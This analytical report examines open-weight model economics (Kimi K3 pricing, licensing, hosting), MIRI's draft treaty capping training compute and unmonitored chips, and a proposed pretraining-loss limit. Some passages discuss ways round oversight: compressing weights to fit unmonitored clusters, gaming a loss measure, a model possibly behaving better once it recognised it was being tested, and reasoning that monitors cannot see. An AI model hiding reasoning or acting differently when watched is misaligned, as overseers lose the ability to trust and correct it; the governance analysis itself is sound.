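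At $2 per chip-hour, renting 64 chips costs about $1.1 million a year. Moonshot charges $10 per million output tokens for K3.1 Pro, so a customer would have to generate about 300 million tokens a day before renting became cheaper. Charges for input tokens would lower that threshold, while engineers' salaries and newer, more expensive chips would raise it. A large software company might reach this volume, but a hospital or a small business would not.

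A host can use the same chips much more efficiently than a small organisation can. Each token goes to 16 of the model's 896 experts, so each expert handles one token in 56 on average. Thousands of simultaneous users generate enough tokens to keep every expert busy, but with twenty users, most experts are idle much of the time and still take up memory. This design lets Moonshot train a better model within a given compute budget, but makes it less practical for a small organisation to run its own copy.

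Reuters likewise cites analysts who expect few customers to run K3 themselves. For most users, open weights mean a choice of hosts, so Moonshot's terms with those hosts matter.

Moonshot AI's licence for K2, from July 2025, required large businesses only to display the model's name. Its K3 licence also requires any company that sells access to the model to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates earn more than $20 million in any twelve months. The technology blog Interconnected calls this threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. Meta later set a similar threshold for Muse Spark Open. Businesses that use K3 only internally need no agreement, whatever their size.

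In August, according to Reuters, Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30 percent of their revenue from K3. If a host pays 30 percent of its price to Moonshot, it has to charge at least

price = cost / 0.7

which is 43 percent more than the cost of running the model. Competition among hosts can push the price down to this level but no further.

Customers who rent K3 may also lose rights they would have if they downloaded the weights. The American data company Databricks forbids its customers to train competing models on the outputs of its Kimi models. The K3 licence contains no such ban, so someone who downloads the weights can train other models on K3's outputs.

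### Prices and revenue after the releases

Moonshot raised its prices as its open models approached the frontier, from $4 per million output tokens for K2.6 to $15 for K3. Artificial Analysis (2026) calculated the average cost of completing a task on its index, which also depends on how many tokens each model uses. K3 cost $0.94 per task, compared with $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 for Opus 4.8. The weaker open models were far cheaper, at $0.32 for GLM-5.2 and $0.04 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. A developer whose model nearly matches the leading ones can charge nearly as much, at least until other developers catch up.

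Competition soon followed. By October, 26 hosts were offering K3, according to ModelIndex.ai's *Kimi K3 API Pricing & Speed* (2026), and the lowest output price was $9. Some of the cheap offers were poor substitutes. One host took 58 seconds to start answering and then produced seven tokens a second. Later that month Moonshot priced K3.1 Pro a third below its own K3 price and at half the price of Opus 5.5.

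Customers can also pay much less than the list price. Coding agents send the same files to the model repeatedly, and a host that stores the processed text can charge less for repeated input. Moonshot charged $3 per million tokens for new input to K3 and $0.30 for stored input, and reported that more than 90 percent of the input in coding work was stored. At 90 percent, the average input price is $0.57 per million tokens. A host with a lower list price that doesn't store input could cost more.

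The effect on the incumbents' revenue is harder to see. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic added more than $65 billion in annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) between May 2025, when it released its coding agent Claude Code to everyone, and August 2026. This growth came while open models were catching up on the tasks Anthropic sold its models for. But K3 had been out for only five weeks by the end of that period, too little time for large customers to switch.

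OpenAI's growth may have slowed more recently. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reports that revenue from July to September was almost triple that of a year earlier. But Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that annualised revenue was about $50 billion by the end of November and had barely changed in two months. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. If growth did stall, open models may have contributed, but so may Anthropic's success, and we can't tell from revenue totals how much either contributed.

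Usage of open models has clearly grown. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August, twice as many as OpenAI's service for developers was processing at the end of March. The comparison leaves out ChatGPT and five months of growth at OpenAI. It also counts tokens rather than revenue, and a token from a cheap open model earns much less than one from a closed model. The earlier estimates that closed models had 80 percent of usage and 96 percent of revenue predate K3. Since then, closed models' share of usage has probably fallen, and their share of revenue has probably fallen by less.

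### What free weights left in place

Customers' bargaining position has improved most. A business that buys from Anthropic can now threaten to switch to a comparable model available from many hosts. K3 accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which makes the threat more credible. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged that a ban on open models would shield companies like his from competition, though he said he had never advocated one (Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*). His acknowledgment suggests that K3 threatens Anthropic's sales.

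Somebody still has to own the chips that run open models. Moonshot turned to Microsoft, Amazon and Google because companies mostly buy AI through the large clouds. If it gets the 30 percent it asked for, the clouds keep 70 percent and pay for the chips and electricity out of that. Free weights therefore move some revenue from Anthropic and OpenAI to these three cloud companies, which also develop their own models. This makes the market for models more competitive but does little for a newcomer without chips.

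The incumbents also keep their products. Cloutier and colleagues prefer Fable partly because of the software around it, such as Claude Code. Switching to K3 takes more than sending requests to a new address, since its answers can become unstable if the surrounding software doesn't return all of its earlier reasoning or if a user switches to it mid-session. Adopters of an open model at the level of a cap would have to do this work themselves.

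Usage data may matter even more. An incumbent that runs its own agent can see where users correct it and which commands fail, and can train the next version on that data if its privacy rules allow. Agent Arena uses the same signals to rank models. Publishing a model's weights helps it spread, but leaves its developer with less usage data. K3 runs on 26 hosts, and Moonshot sees only the traffic that passes through its own service.

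### Commodity or moving frontier

Cloutier and colleagues report that many investors fear models will become a commodity, and that Anthropic and OpenAI will lose their profit margins if open models remain good enough at a fraction of the price. The argument is strongest for tasks with a fixed standard of success. A programmer who checks every change may be satisfied with last year's best model, and as capabilities rise, several models become good enough for more kinds of work. Ergo is aimed at such customers.

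The opposing view is that the leaders keep finding new things to sell. OpenAI opened a gap with reasoning models in September 2024, and Anthropic opened another with reliable agents in November 2025. Lambert expects the next gaps in fields such as accounting, law and healthcare, where good training data is private and success is harder to measure. The leaders pay very large sums for new training environments (simulated workplaces where a model can practise), and their followers buy similar ones later at a steep discount. Lambert still expects Anthropic and OpenAI to become extremely profitable, but only if they keep opening new gaps. If progress on coding stalled, much of their business revenue might depend on customer relationships, habit and better products.

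A cap would support the first view by stopping the leaders from pulling ahead with larger models. But models can also improve a lot through training after pretraining. OpenAI probably built o1 on a base model it already had, and K3.1 Pro scored 54 points higher than K3 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 without new pretraining. If the cap doesn't limit that later training, incumbents can keep pulling ahead this way, with more chips and usage data than their followers have. Open developers would probably still catch up within months, but incumbents could charge a premium until then.

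## The proposed treaty limit on training and its effect on open models

A cap that covers only pretraining lets incumbents keep pulling ahead through later training. The most detailed proposal for a compute cap would limit both stages and also restrict research into better methods. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all mental tasks until such systems could be made safe, which could take decades. The paper concedes that governments are not yet willing to sign.

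MIRI's proposed limit is far below the compute used to train the best existing models, open or closed. A newcomer could therefore never legally train a model at the incumbents' level, and existing open models would matter much more.

### What the agreement would limit

| Activity | Threshold | Rule above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training | 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
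| Any training run | 10²² FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Keeping AI chips together | 16 H100-equivalents | Must be in a declared, monitored facility |

An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s could perform 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. The chip limit supports the training limits because nobody could train a forbidden model on unmonitored chips in a reasonable time.

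A developer planning a run above 10²² FLOP would have to hand over its code, give inspectors supervised access to its data, and use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. Singapore's SEA-LION took about 2 × 10²² FLOP of additional training, so a similar project would need both countries' permission to teach an existing model Southeast Asian languages. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, was less strict for small developers. It gave the decision to a global agency, and a run could go ahead if the agency did not respond within 30 days.

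The research restrictions cover work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as decentralised training methods and better AI chips. Funding, teaching and publishing banned research are also prohibited. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but consider them necessary here. They use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a fixed compute limit would permit ever stronger models, and ordinary home computers might eventually be enough to train a dangerous one.

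### Existing models and published weights

No clause in MIRI's draft bans publishing weights. The limits apply to training, and people could keep using models made before the agreement, including those trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, published alongside the draft, says this explicitly. It adds that people could post-train these models up to the 10²³ FLOP limit, because the draft counts any further training of an older model as post-training.

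The exemption is partly practical. Scher and colleagues estimated that between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. They write that preventing people from using these models is not feasible, since many of their weights are public. Large modifications can still feasibly be prevented because they require many chips in one place.

Developers could also publish new models that stayed within the limits. The ban on publishing applies to banned research, and a monitored model would use only approved methods, so releasing its weights should not disclose any banned research. The coalition's technical body could demand copies of monitored models for testing, but other governments would get access only with the owner's consent. Rules on release might come separately. Scher and colleagues suggest, as one step governments could take now, that the United States and China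 agree on standards for open weights to address chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

Miotti's 2023 draft treaty has the same ceiling but no exemption for existing models. It bans the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of any system trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Publishing the weights of Llama 3.1 405B would be an illegal transfer, and keeping a copy on a hard disk would be illegal possession. For models trained with between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP, both users and developers would have to show that they followed safeguards, which might include information security requirements. Even the smallest Qwen2.5 model that DeepSeek used for distillation, with 1.5 billion parameters, took about 160 times the 10²¹ FLOP threshold to train.

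If governments could enforce it, Miotti's stricter rule would leave incumbents with a smaller advantage. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to withdraw their best models and start again at a level that many rivals could afford. MIRI's exemption lets everyone keep the models they have, which favours whoever has the best ones. But Miotti's ban would be much easier to enforce against a company than against thousands of people with copied files. His example of how to stop a dangerous model from spreading is to withdraw access to the developer's service, which would not affect weights that people had already downloaded.

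### The strongest open models would be old ones

Most open models that have competed with the leaders exceed the proposed ceiling. The estimates assume 36 trillion training tokens for Qwen3.8-Max and 30 trillion for Kimi K3.

| Open model | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the 10²⁴ ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 38 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 21 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 19 |
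| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 10 |
| gpt-oss-120B (OpenAI) | 5 × 10²⁴ | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 7.6 × 10²³ | 0.8 |

Training a new model up to the ceiling would cost about $1.4 million at the chip prices used earlier, and MIRI estimates about $1 million. Hundreds of companies and universities could pay that, but their models would still not match the incumbents', because xAI used about 500 times as much compute to train Grok 4 and could keep selling the model. The earlier calculation of how soon a follower catches up was based on a leader that had stopped at the cap, but under MIRI's agreement the leaders would have stopped far above it.

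A newcomer's best starting point would then be an open model released before the agreement, which nobody could withdraw. K3 and its successors would be worth more than they are today, when open models soon fall behind. If the research ban held, the incumbents could not use new methods to surpass them, and a good open model might stay competitive for many years.

The ban would also preserve whatever gap existed between open models and the incumbents' models when the agreement took effect. Open developers usually close such a gap within months by training new models, but the agreement would forbid them to train one large enough. The exemption covers any model created before the agreement, so incumbents would also keep their unreleased models. All developers would have a reason to finish a giant run before the deadline, and those with the most chips could finish the largest.

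An incumbent could still publish an old model later, and governments could pay it to do so or make publication part of the agreement. Releasing it would do more for competition than any new training the agreement permits. It would also put the most capable existing systems beyond anyone's control, which the treaty's drafters would presumably resist.

New models trained at the ceiling might still be good, because MIRI expected the agreement to take effect one or two years after publication, and training methods would improve in the meantime. If efficiency rose threefold a year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP after two years would match a run with nine times as much compute using the original methods. An analysis MIRI published in December 2025 suggests that progress might be faster, with the compute needed to match earlier models falling by as much as 60-fold a year. There is also evidence of rapid progress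 from DeepSeek's V3, which overtook Llama 3.1 405B on science questions with far less compute. Older models like Llama would therefore soon lose their advantage over new ones trained at the ceiling. K3 would keep its advantage longer, because Moonshot trained it with recent methods and 19 times as much compute as the ceiling allows.

Mixture-of-experts models would do well under the ceiling. Qwen4-35B-A3B, for example, has 3 billion active parameters, so a model like it could train on about 55 trillion tokens before reaching the limit. It could also partly make up for having less training compute by reasoning for longer. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), a study for a MIRI fellowship, estimates that cutting training compute by a factor of ten requires about 25 times as much inference compute to compensate. Its figures for one science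 test, 1.6 million tokens against 111,300, imply a factor of only about 14. In either case, the gains from longer reasoning level off, and models with more training compute score higher at any given number of tokens.

Longer reasoning also needs more chips, so among companies with the same open weights, those that can afford to run them for longer get better answers. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues for a similar reason that rapid growth in the compute used to run models would make open weights less important.

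### How far developers could improve an old model

The post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP leaves room for many useful changes. K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so the 6ND formula allows it

10²³ / (6 × 104 billion) ≈ 160 billion tokens

of additional training. That is more than the roughly 100 billion that AI Singapore used for SEA-LION, and more than the 130 billion that MiniMax might have obtained from its alleged conversations with Claude. A developer could adapt K3 to a new language or train it on a large set of a closed model's outputs. Above a tenth of that amount, 16 billion tokens, it would need the inspectors' approval.

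The limit would restrict large-scale reinforcement learning. Turning V3 into R1 cost DeepSeek about 5 percent as much as training V3, which suggests it took up to 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP. The true figure may be lower, because chips work less efficiently when a model spends much of its training time writing answers. Cursor used an estimated 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train its coding model Composer 2, which is 180 times the limit, so companies could no longer build a competitive product this way.

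Incumbents would face the same limit on their own older models, which they could keep improving if the cap covered only pretraining. However, the draft sets the limit for each run and has no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. A developer might split a large programme into ten runs of 10²³ FLOP each. Each run would need approval from inspectors, who could refuse it, but a rule for totalling the runs would be safer than relying on their discretion.

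Scher and colleagues have several reasons for limiting changes to old models. New methods that make much better use of fine-tuning could produce a large jump in capability with little warning. Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, and MIRI adds that a dangerous one may be impossible to contain afterwards. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance. Scher and colleagues also worry that the research ban would be harder to verify if many people had a model that could do AI research by itself.

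The proposed treaty's treatment of open models depends on timing. Scher and colleagues left existing models alone because they judged in November 2025 that even the best were not yet dangerous in the sense that mattered to them. Open developers have released far stronger models since then. If negotiators concluded that some of these could already cause a catastrophe or automate much of AI research, a limit on new training would not be enough. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments would then also have to control inference, using more invasive measures. Users of open models would lose much of the freedom that the current draft leaves them.

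### Would the free weights fit on unmonitored chips?

Owning a copy of K3 is useful only to someone who can run it. MIRI's documents do not work through the case of a particular open model, but the calculation needs only the number of parameters and the memory of the chips. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and at 4 bits, or half a byte, each, they take up

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes

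An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so sixteen have

16 × 80 gigabytes = 1.28 terabytes

The weights alone are therefore 120 gigabytes too large for the biggest cluster of H100s that could stay unmonitored. The actual download is larger, at 1.56 terabytes, and the chips also need memory for the text they are processing. Splitting the model between two small clusters at different sites would not help, because the draft treats chips that work together over a network as one cluster.

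The original draft had a gap, however, because it measured clusters by computing speed and ignored memory. Nvidia's H200 is about as fast as the H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory, so sixteen of them hold about 2.26 terabytes. K3 would fit on these with plenty of room, and the owner would not have had to declare them.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) closes this gap, though for another reason. The concern was that somebody could secretly train a large model on thousands of small clusters linked over the internet, each just below the limit. MIRI's new definition also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in sixteen H100s. According to MIRI, this nearly doubles the cost of such an operation and forces it to use five times as many sites. The new definition would also bring the sixteen H200s under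 monitoring, even if their owner only wanted to run K3.

Stronger compression would get K3 back under the limit. Its weights fit into 1.28 terabytes at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At 3 bits they take up 1.05 terabytes, which leaves 230 gigabytes for users' text. Moonshot trained K3 to work at 4 bits, so compressing it further would probably make it less accurate. The earlier treaty draft also restricted research that improved the efficiency of AI "development, deployment, or use", which would include better compression. The November version restricts only methods that greatly improve models or reduce the compute needed to develop them, so it seems to allow work on compression.

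An owner could also keep part of the model in a server's ordinary memory, which the new limit doesn't count. But this memory is much slower. The server has to read about 52 gigabytes of K3's parameters for each token, and a server processor with twelve channels of DDR5-4800 memory can read about 460 gigabytes a second. At that rate, it could produce at most nine tokens a second for a single user, which might be fast enough for a researcher willing to wait but is too slow for a company serving customers.

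Most other open models would fit without such measures. At 8 bits per parameter, DeepSeek-R1 needs 0.67 terabytes and Meta's Muse Spark Open needs 0.82. At 4 bits, DeepSeek V4-Pro needs 0.8 terabytes and Qwen3.8-Max needs 1.2, though Qwen3.8-Max would leave little memory for anything else. A university or medium-sized company could therefore run a fairly strong model without supervision, and the K3 result affects only the very largest models. But Scher and colleagues say that the limit might have to fall to 8 H100-equivalents. If the memory limit also fell, to 0.64 terabytes, neither R1 at 8 bits nor V4-Pro at 4 bits would fit.

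Better hardware would not remove the limit either. A fixed budget now buys more computing power each year, but under the agreement an unmonitored cluster could become cheaper but not more powerful. The ban on research into better chips would also slow the fall in price.

### Dependence on whoever supervises the chips

A company that wanted to run K3 as published would need chips in a monitored facility, though it could still own them. Scher and colleagues would let large data centres stay where they are, under private ownership, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger centre and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues do not consider this very burdensome, since cloud customers already work this way, and running an old model would remain a permitted use.

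Cloud customers who dislike the terms can now buy their own machines. Under the agreement, they could do this only up to the 16-chip limit. The coalition's technical body could order chips switched off if it could not verify how they were being used, and the monitoring equipment might allow governments to disable them remotely. The technical body could also slow the connections between chips to prevent training, which needs faster connections than inference. Running K3 also depends on fast connections between many chips, so this restriction could slow the largest open models.

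The United States and China could each veto the technical body's decisions. Countries outside the coalition would be worse off. They could download any published weights, but members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips and might also cut off their access to cloud computing and commercial models. In a post on these countries, MIRI notes that without many chips they could not run existing high-end models at a competitive cost, and suggests that members ban imports of their AI services. A company in such a country could therefore download K3 for free but might not be able to build a business on it.

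Scher and colleagues respond to the broader objection that their plan could enable authoritarian rule. They accept that governments could abuse centralised chips, monitored training and the tracking of researchers. But they argue that the present course is more dangerous, because a private company would probably build superintelligence with little public oversight, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of the world's most powerful technology. As safeguards against abuse, they propose shared international control, narrowly defined powers and transparency. MIRI also presents supervised chips as a benefit of membership, with technical and financial help for poorer countries.

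This reply is strong if superintelligence is as close and as dangerous as the treaty's proponents believe, because depending on a supervised data centre would then be a minor drawback. It is weaker on competition. A large cloud company could charge newcomers more than it charges its own AI division, or make them wait longer for chips, without any government abusing its powers. The draft does not require operators of monitored facilities to serve all customers on equal terms. Negotiators could add that requirement without weakening the limits on training, because inspectors would be watching the same chips whoever rented them.

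## A limit on prediction error and what equal base models leave unequal

MIRI's draft treaty would limit both training compute and research into better methods. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki suggested instead limiting how well a pretrained model can predict text, however much compute a developer used to train it. Base models at that limit would be about equally good at prediction, so a free one would give newcomers roughly the same starting point as incumbents. But figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published in the debate that followed suggest that developers can turn equally good base models into very unequal products.

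### Limiting the result instead of the operations

Pachocki's measure is pretraining loss. At each point in a text it has not seen before, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the tokens that actually came next had the probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, the loss is

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Perplexity, the term OpenAI prefers, is e^L, so a limit on one is also a limit on the other. OpenAI tests its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and reports that OpenAI's models began solving open problems in mathematics at about 0.76. That is a fall in perplexity from about 2.7 to 2.1. A perplexity of 2.7 means that the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice between 2.7 equally likely tokens.

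The difference looks small, but according to MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). This makes it hard to choose a safe limit in advance.

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss is a practical measure for this because it sums up general ability in one number, keeps changing after models have mastered the usual benchmarks, and is available before reinforcement learning begins.

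On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, built on the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. These limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

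A loss limit could slow developers that a compute cap would not. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, and many with far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Anthropic's reply. Each of those models used less than a fifth of the compute estimated for Grok 4, yet some were the best available.

A loss limit would also prevent a leader from using better pretraining methods to get a better base model, as the leader could under a compute cap. The methods would only make the same base model cheaper, and followers would benefit as soon as the methods spread. Suppose that reaching the limit takes 10²⁶ FLOP at first, which would cost about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour. If each year algorithms become 2.8 times as efficient and chips provide 1.49 times as much compute per dollar, the cost falls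 by a factor of 4.2 a year, to about $2 million after three years. Many outsiders could then train a base model as good as the law allowed, even if nobody gave one away.

### The same loss with different abilities

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes the publication of OpenAI's figures and adds Anthropic's own, but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. The first is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. The table shows some of the losses and capability scores from his article, as 机器之心 reports them.

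| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

Each company measures loss on its own code and in its own units, so Claude's lower figures do not mean that Claude predicts text better than GPT. The scores come from Anthropic's adaptation of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which adds private benchmarks, and they are not comparable with the public ECI scores given earlier. Anthropic also tested Claude with its best internal settings and OpenAI's models with public settings. This may raise Claude's scores relative to OpenAI's, but it does not affect comparisons between two models from the same company.

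Those comparisons support Kaplan's conclusion, quoted by Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one. The three Sonnet models have nearly the same loss, yet the last scored 10.5 points higher than the first. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points below it. A loss limit of 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

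The first three rows are close to an experimental test of the counterweight argument. If OpenAI had published GPT-4o's base model in 2024, newcomers would have had about as good a starting point as o1 and o3 had. Without OpenAI's method of training models to reason, they could still have ended up 15 to 22 points behind. By comparison, GPT-4.5's better pretraining raised its score by about 10 points over GPT-4o's.

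OpenAI's longer record is similar. Mowshowitz observes that its loss hardly changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, so nearly all of its progress came from post-training and reasoning. The measurement may miss some improvement, because OpenAI has little held-out code and changed how it splits text into tokens with GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, and an equally good model has a higher loss. But a company that stayed among the leaders for years with almost the same loss must have gotten most of its advantage from something other than lower loss.

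Pretraining has mattered more in 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures and found that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The pseudonymous gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests a mundane explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. Growth in OpenAI's score on the public ECI did not speed up nearly as much, so a given fall in loss does not bring a fixed gain in ability. Anthropic still made gains that loss does not capture. From Fable 5 in June to Fable 5.1 in August, its loss fell only from 0.250 to 0.248, but its score rose by 4.7 points.

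### How fast models improve at a fixed loss

These examples come from two leading companies, and Kaplan chose them to make a case. A broader estimate comes from Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, a study from the research group Aether. Vladimir Ivanov collected 19 open-weight reasoning models with public base models and public ECI scores. They range from 8 billion to a trillion parameters and came out between January 2025 and July 2026. Because the base models were public, he could measure their loss himself, on web text, code and other material written after all of them had been trained. He adjusted the results for differences in how the models split text into tokens, and then fitted the formula

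ECI score = a + b × loss of the base model + c × release date

The last term captures improvement that a lower loss does not explain. Ivanov found that c was 6.9 points a year, with a 95 percent interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so progress at a fixed loss was

6.9 / 13.3 ≈ 52 percent

as fast as progress at the open frontier, with an interval of 35 to 75 percent. If that held under a limit, capping loss would roughly halve the speed of progress.

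The formula explains 90 percent of the variation in scores, and the result barely changes with the kind of text used to measure loss. That stability partly answers a criticism of OpenAI's figures, that newer models do better on code simply because developers now train them on more of it. But the sample has only 19 models and omits DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not fit on Ivanov's machine. The estimate also varied more when he looked at a single developer's models. The release date is a proxy for several things, including better reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and closer preparation for benchmarks. Some of the gain may have come from training on the outputs of closed models, a method the leaders cannot use to improve on their own best models.

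Ivanov doubts that the figure would carry over to closed models, especially if a limit left post-training and longer reasoning as the only ways to improve. Developers would then put more researchers and chips into both, which could push the rate above 52 percent, but the easy gains from post-training could also run out without better base models. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI that does AI research better than any human. They still support a loss limit because they want progress to slow and consider an incomplete limit better than none.

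As a rough estimate from Ivanov's rate, if everyone had the same free base model and the incumbents' post-training was six months ahead, they would lead by about 3.5 points on the public ECI. Epoch AI found an eight-point gap between open and closed models in May 2026, so sharing the base model would remove more than half of it. If the incumbents' post-training was a year ahead, they would lead by about 7 points, and sharing the base model would barely narrow the gap.

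### How long a lead in post-training lasts

DeepSeek's R1 appeared four months after OpenAI previewed o1, which suggests that outsiders can copy even a major advance quickly. Anthropic may have taken longer. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* notes that OpenAI's progress on the ECI roughly doubled its pace in the second half of 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that both changes had the same cause, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which reached Anthropic a year later. The usual explanation for Anthropic's acceleration is that coding agents had begun to speed up its research, and the public scores are not enough to tell which explanation is right. If nostalgebraist is right, a company with plenty of money, chips and good researchers needed about a year to make full use of a rival's advance.

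To post-train at this scale, a newcomer would need not only a method but also its own reinforcement-learning environments, which it would have to build or buy. Anthropic runs thousands of them. Incumbents can also run many more experiments, as the comparison of research budgets showed, and their unreleased models may help them find the next method. Anthropic's best internal model in November scored 186.3, almost 7 points above Fable 5.2. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki expects that breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them.

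Kaplan's other two objections suggest that a loss limit would make these advantages more important. One is that developers could easily evade the limit. A developer could change the final phase of pretraining, or train the model on a goal other than predicting the next token, and report a worse loss without making the product worse. Customers do not pay for a low loss, so the developer would give up almost nothing. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never writes the letter Z assigns zero probability to any word containing it, which makes its loss infinite however capable it is. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones, and could find it hard to say what counts as cheating when a company has other reasons to change its training.

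Without inspections, a loss limit would be harder to evade for developers who publish their weights than for the incumbents. Anyone can measure the loss of a published base model, as Ivanov did, and can train it a little further to see whether the developer has hidden some of its ability. Outsiders can do this with a closed model only if its owner gives them access. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, which would reduce this difference.

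Kaplan also expects companies to respond to a limit by using smaller base models and much heavier reinforcement learning, or even by moving ordinary text prediction into that later stage. He thinks this could be more dangerous than better pretraining, because a flaw in how an environment gives rewards can teach a model to misbehave. Anthropic ran an automated test for misaligned behaviour on four models that had entered post-training together. Models with larger base models scored better, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2 (lower is better). Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was the most likely to recognise that it was being tested and may have behaved better as a result.

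OpenAI has the opposite worry, that models with better pretraining can do more reasoning without writing it down, so monitors cannot see it. Whichever view of safety is right, heavier use of reinforcement learning would favour the companies with the most training environments, chips and user data.

### Publishing a base model or a finished one

A fully trained model is worth more than a base model to a newcomer trying to catch up with the incumbents. A newcomer that receives only a base model has to do all the post-training itself. A fully trained model gives it the results of the publisher's post-training immediately, along with outputs it can use to teach other models. It can also train the model further, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro and Cursor with Composer 2.

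A base model remains useful for longer than a finished one. Under a fixed loss limit, no later base model could legally predict text better, so a developer could apply the newest methods to the original each year. A finished model published on the same day would fall about 7 points behind in a year at Ivanov's rate, unless somebody kept training it. It may also have unwanted habits from its first post-training that later developers find hard to remove. Meta published both versions of Llama 3.1 405B, which gives newcomers the advantages of each. Neither version includes the environments and methods that Meta will use for its next model.

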